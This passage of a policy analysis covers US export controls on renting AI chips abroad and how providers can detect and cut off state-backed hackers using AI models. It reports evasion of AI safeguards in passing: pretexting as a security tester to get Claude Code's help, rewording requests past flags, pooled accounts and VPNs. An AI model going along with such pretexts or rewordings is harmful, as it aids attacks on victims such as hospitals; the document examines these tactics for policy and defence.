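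Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". In May BIS had told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may dispute any penalty for past business.

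The "knowledge" requirement protects a supplier who was honestly deceived, but not one who avoided asking. Being aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. This standard resembles the constructive knowledge that many governments would accept under the Corfu Channel duty, but it applies to companies rather than states.

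The test depends on where both the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so it covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company but may not cover a Singaporean company with a small Chinese shareholder. BIS nonetheless expects data centres and exporters to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A front company with a Singaporean owner on paper could still pass these checks. BIS calls them "due diligence", but companies owe them to the American government, so they are separate from the duty that states may owe each other.

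Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption will be hard to check, because recommenders and large language models can run on the same chips. A social media company could rent chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night without the data centre's operator noticing.

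A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exempt companies are still subject to the control on serving Chinese customers.

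### How many chips is 12 million units?

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip works at several levels of precision, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's specifications give the H200 about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, leaving out a shortcut for skipping zeros that the regulations ignore. The calculation is then:

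- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for each H200
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed the threshold

This fits the January rule, which puts the H200 below 21,000 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them would reach the threshold. Companies usually install these chips in servers of eight, so it would take about 95 H200 servers or 42 B200 servers.

That is a lot of computing power, but much less than the leading laboratories use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H200s would need about two years to perform that many. But they could run an existing model for many users at once, and could easily serve a state's hacking unit.

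The threshold also measures capacity rather than total use. A customer that rented 800 H200s for a weekend would exceed it, but one that rented 700 for years would not. Egan and Heim's proposal for customer checks would have counted all the calculations in a project, which is a better measure of training.

BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as a single system. This stops an operator from dividing one large service among several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators. Renting this way would suit running models better than training one large model, because training works best when the chips are closely connected.

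### What the rule leaves alone

The rule does not apply to ordinary API use of a model hosted in the United States, because the licence requirement depends on chips moving abroad or being used differently there. No chip leaves the country when someone abroad sends a prompt. Wiley says the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The rule is less clear about rented chips in American data centres. BIS refers to "overseas" data centres in its summary but says "wherever located" in the background section. The second phrase sounds broader, but the licence requirement covers only exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Selling chips to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, so this rule probably doesn't reduce the number of chips a Chinese company can rent there.

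| Case | Does the remote-access control apply? |
|---|---|
| A Beijing company rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to train a model | Yes |
| The same company rents 500 H200s there | No, if no linked data centre takes it over the threshold |
| The same company rents 1,000 H200s in Virginia | Probably not |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia for recommendations | No |
| A company from a country outside Macau and group D:5 rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia | No |
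| State A's operator sends prompts to a model in the United States | No |

A model hosted abroad is harder to classify. BIS covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power and says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. If an AI company in Malaysia used a thousand chips to answer requests from Chinese businesses, BIS might count that as indirect access. But A's operator would use far too little computing power to matter, even if A were on the list.

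The gap for American data centres is awkward because the US government has more authority over them than over data centres in Malaysia. It could require them to identify their foreign customers, as BIS proposed in 2024. Instead, it now expects foreign data centres to investigate who owns their customers, even though American ones may not have to.

### Pressure on countries that tolerate evasion

In the rule, BIS also warns governments that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. Commerce may also place foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods and technology.

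The United States expects other governments not to let third parties use their territory in a harmful way, which resembles the Corfu Channel duty. But it does not claim that international law requires Malaysia to cooperate. Such a claim would be hard to defend, because renting computers to a Chinese company does not by itself violate any state's rights, even if the rental evades an American licence requirement. The United States also doubts that the duty binds states in cyberspace.

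The United States can usually refuse to export its chips without accusing anyone of a breach, so the threatened measures do not work like countermeasures. Import restrictions are harder to justify because they may conflict with trade agreements, in which case the United States would need a defence such as their national security exceptions.

Trade pressure has practical advantages over a legal claim. The United States does not need a court with jurisdiction or proof of what the Malaysian government knew, and it can act before any attack. But this freedom also makes the pressure unpredictable. BIS does not say in its summary what counts as tolerating evasion, how much a country with a small export control office must do, or whether the country will get a warning first.

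If Malaysia tightened its rules in response, that would be weak evidence of a customary duty, because Malaysia might simply want to keep buying chips. State C could not easily copy the method, because it works only for a country that controls something others badly need. The American government would use it to stop evasion of American controls, which might not help State C if the hostile state were not in group D:5.

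The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of broad chip controls, in 2025 amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The November rule imposes a new licence requirement on far fewer countries, but it regulates more of what foreign data centres do. For example, a Malaysian company may need American permission to rent machines it owns in Malaysia to a customer that Malaysian law lets it serve.

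### Can BIS enforce it?

Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said it would close loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). This reasoning is sound for training. If the United States refuses to sell a Chinese laboratory a thousand chips because the laboratory might train a military model on them, the United States has little reason to let it rent the same chips in another country.

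Enforcement is the harder part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen another BIS rule written outside the bureau. That does not necessarily make the rule bad, but BIS must now interpret a text it did not draft.

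BIS will also have to process licences for data centres worldwide, read monthly reports on five countries and decide which governments tolerate evasion. Its announcement mentions no more staff or money. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity among the unresolved questions.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how slow enforcement can be. In a joint statement quoted by ABC News, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. In November 2026 the departments were still promising to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred",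 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

That investigation concerned physical chips, which inspectors can count. To enforce the control on renting, they also need to know who is using the chips, and that information is in the operator's contracts and billing records. The billing records should show how much capacity each customer rents, so BIS can check the threshold fairly easily once it has them, but establishing the customer's real owner will be much harder. BIS agents also need the local government's help to inspect a foreign data centre. Singapore provided that help in 2025, and BIS still put the country on its list of five.

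Complying will cost data centres money. BIS used its power under the 2018 act to put the rule into effect without advance notice and comment, though companies can send comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, which could leave expensive chips idle when demand from one group falls. For the January rule, BIS predicted about 100 more licence applications a year and only 28.3 extra hours of paperwork. That estimate plainly leaves out most of the work of screening remote users.

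Politics may matter more than staffing. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. When asked about the dispute between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". A president may reasonably weigh one company's rentals against a trade truce, but a third state harmed by a model trained on those chips would have no say in the decision.

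## How much misuse would be prevented, and how much displaced?

Closing a state-backed operator's account displaces the misuse instead of preventing it if the operator can continue the operation with another model. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but there is good evidence on how capable the alternative models are and some evidence on which ones operators use.

### After the account closes

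If the company in State B bans State A's operator, the operator's easiest response is to register again. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that tried a script designed to open premium accounts automatically and get past the puzzles and text-message codes meant to prevent this. Another group used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so a ban on one account hardly interrupts the work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, probably at a Chinese contractor for provincial governments, who got around its block on China with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. All of these operators stayed on hosted services, where a provider could find them again.

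The operator can also download an open-weight model and run it on A's own computers. B then hosts nothing that A is using, so State C can hold only A responsible, and must prove attribution. If the operator instead moves to a hosted service in a country with weaker rules, that country becomes the host state, and C has to start again with a government that may not accept any duty.

Some apparent alternatives to hosted AI services are hosted too. Google found that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, used malware that sent requests to Hugging Face, a platform for open models. Hugging Face could block such requests, though the group could then try to run a model itself. Google also found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

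### How far behind are the alternatives?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by how long they take to match a given level of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

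The lag in hacking ability looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

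These estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Raschka counts only closed models available to the public, which leaves out the restricted hacking models that companies offer to vetted customers. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

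Price does not prevent misusers from switching models. At advertised prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

### What state-backed hackers use

The best evidence comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm that has obtained scripts and logs from hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese government. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that these groups like DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly powerful and has few safeguards. One group used it to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to collect 1,000 network addresses and map a company's web domains. TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI.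 That doesn't show that AI caused the whole increase, and the firm could not always tell which model a group had used.

TeamT5 had not recorded any use of Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, and thinks it costs hackers too much to run. So the open-weight models hackers use in practice may lag further behind than the best one does.

Some Chinese groups still used American services. One posed as an engineer running a security test to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. A small company that sells hacking tools asked ChatGPT for help decrypting a stolen database of Signal messages. TeamT5's chief analyst said hackers want Western models but have to work much harder to get past the models' safeguards.

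Refusals push some users to other services. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) records a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to break into systems, while Western services refused the offensive tasks. It mentions no link to a government.

Most of this evidence concerns Chinese groups, which have strong domestic models to choose from. Iranian or North Korean operators can download the same weights, but there is less public evidence that they do.

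### Which jobs need the best model?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that routine hacking no longer needs a leading model. He cites a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, giving vague instructions and letting the models supply most of the technique. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly concludes that open and closed models can both handle tasks of less than eight hours.

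An open-weight model could do nearly everything that A's operator needed for the attack on C's hospitals. It could also do nearly everything that most propaganda requires, because readers will not notice that the text came from a six-month-old model.

The strongest model matters more for finding unknown flaws in well-tested software and for running a long attack with little supervision. Even for these tasks, what requires the strongest model is changing. When a software maker publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack users who have not yet received the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mancini's *Google* (2026) also reports that Google's chief threat analyst said recent autonomous attacks exploit unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, without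 using groundbreaking methods.

There is less evidence on weapons, because AISI's results cover only hacking. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with (CAISI, 2026). A user who runs an open-weight model privately can get around any safeguards it has.

Shutting A's operator out of ordinary hosted models would therefore displace most of the misuse in the hospital case, but blocking its access to the best hacking models would probably prevent some attacks for several months.

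### Finding operators by what they do

A provider can also look for suspicious behaviour without knowing the customer's real name. Investigators might start with one account, then search for others that share its payment details, network addresses, working hours or wording. A high volume of requests can also be a clue. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. Google's team also says that providers can use network data to spot the relay software that operators use to pool accounts.

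The next step is to compare the accounts with outside evidence. OpenAI (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Two security companies had already published research on the hacking groups involved. The accounts in OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) used network infrastructure related to known Chinese groups.

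This method works even when an operator has a genuine passport or a stolen access key, but it works badly on single requests. The hacker in Addis Ababa said his attacks were authorised tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each of them by rewording the request.

### Who may tell whom?

An operator who spreads work across several companies is easier to find if those companies share information. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members can share information about threats, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives attackers' identities and technical signs of an attack as examples. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company said they would also use the forum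 to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, welcomed this but argued that wider sharing needs more explicit government oversight.

Competition law is one obstacle to information sharing among the Frontier Model Forum's members, because they are rivals. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that their exchanges are confidential and comply with antitrust rules. Congress passed a law in 2015 to protect companies that share technical signs of hacking, but wrote it to expire unless renewed. It would also be poorly suited to sharing information about propaganda accounts that don't hack anyone.

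Privacy law also limits what companies can share. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers may volunteer the contents of users' messages, with exceptions such as emergencies that threaten life. How far the act covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled. In the European Union, names and network addresses can be personal data, which a company needs a legal basis to share. EU law does recognise preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests. A malicious web domain is therefore much easier to pass on than a customer's conversations. B could clarify the rules with a law covering reports to its own government and warnings to foreign victims. Without such a law, a company's lawyers may advise it to share very little with C.

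### One hundred operators among a million customers

Any method of detection will also flag some innocent customers. Take an invented service with one million accounts, 100 of which belong to state-backed operators. A check catches 90 percent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- Hostile accounts flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Innocent accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
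- Share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9 percent

A company that closed every flagged account would lock out about 111 innocent customers for each hostile operator. Reviewing the accounts instead, at half an hour each, would take about 5,000 hours.

Now suppose the company runs a second check with the same error rates on the flagged accounts. If the checks are independent, an innocent customer who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent customers to fail the second. In that case, 81 hostile accounts and about 100 innocent ones remain flagged, so 45 percent of the flags are correct and the review takes about 90 hours. But the company now misses 19 hostile accounts instead of 10.

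Real checks are rarely independent. If two checks examine the same prompts, a security tester who fails one will probably fail the other. The table shows what happens if half of the innocent customers who fail the first check also fail the second. It also shows the effect of using one check on a smaller, riskier group.

| Method | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
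|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all accounts | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
| Two overlapping checks | 81 | About 5,000 | 1.6% |
| One check on 10,000 customers who want hacking tools, 50 of them hostile | 45 | About 100 | 31% |

The best second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as the phishing address that OpenAI matched to an account. A warning from C would also work, because C's evidence comes from the attacked network rather than the customer's prompts.

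The 90 percent figure is probably too high, since operators learn what triggers a check and change their behaviour. If each of two independent checks caught only half of the hostile accounts, requiring both to flag an account would find 25 operators and still flag about 100 innocent customers.

### Is delay worth the trouble?

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would prefer that governments focus on securing their networks. If A's operator can download a good enough model, identity checks burden honest customers and stop few attacks.

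The best reply comes from the same newsletter, in a passage about police operations against criminal hacking services. Police disrupted one service, Bumblebee, in May 2024, but it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Uren still thinks the operations are worthwhile, because criminals have to spend time rebuilding their methods and trust each other less. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a state has more money than a criminal gang and replacing an AI model can be easier than replacing a criminal supplier. But an operator who switches models still has to adapt the tools and may have to accept worse results.

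Delay also helps if defenders use the time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If a closed model can find a flaw in hospital software in January and an open-weight model can find it in July, the software's maker has six months to release a fix and hospitals have to install it, which many would do late. One critic of open releases, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that hospitals cannot adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

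Host states can also affect how long the lag lasts. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is one of the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. If distillation helps such companies catch up, stopping it would slow improvements to the models that operators turn to when they are refused service. This may be a better reason for a host state to act against distillation than any duty it owes to others.

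Displacement also hurts defenders, because an operator who moves to a private model leaves no records with a provider. In the campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user came back after ChatGPT's refusal and had it edit a report on the attack, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*. OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation from those sessions. Providers therefore have reason to preserve evidence and warn victims when they close an account, but not to leave the account open while an attack continues.

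The displacement argument is strong against checking everyone who uses an ordinary model. It is much weaker against restricting the best hacking tools, where a few months' lead is valuable. It is weakest against closing an account known to be in use for an attack on a hospital, because even a day's interruption might give the hospital time to protect its systems.

### Four tools compared

Know-your-customer checks and behavioural monitoring work best together because they use different evidence. None of the four tools works against an operator who runs an open-weight model on A's own computers.

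| | KYC checks | Controls on model access | Controls on rented computing power | Behavioural monitoring with reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can it identify? | The person or company named on the account | Nobody by itself, so it depends on a list or on KYC | Large renters and their parent companies | Linked accounts, and sometimes the group behind them |
| How do operators evade it? | Front companies, forged documents, resellers | Front companies, servers in permitted countries | Hidden owners, several unconnected suppliers | Cover stories, pooled accounts, work split among providers |
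| What does it miss? | Stolen access keys | Users who appear to be domestic, foreign models | Ordinary API use, small rentals | Requests that look routine |
| How much does it burden lawful users? | Heavily if it covers everyone, moderately if limited to risky tools | Very heavily if broad, as in June 2026, and little if it names customers | Little for most people, heavily for data centres | Little paperwork, but less privacy and some wrongful bans |
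| What is its legal footing? | Mostly company policy in the United States | Disputed for remote use, with no court ruling | A binding US rule since November 2026 | Company terms, with legal limits on sharing |
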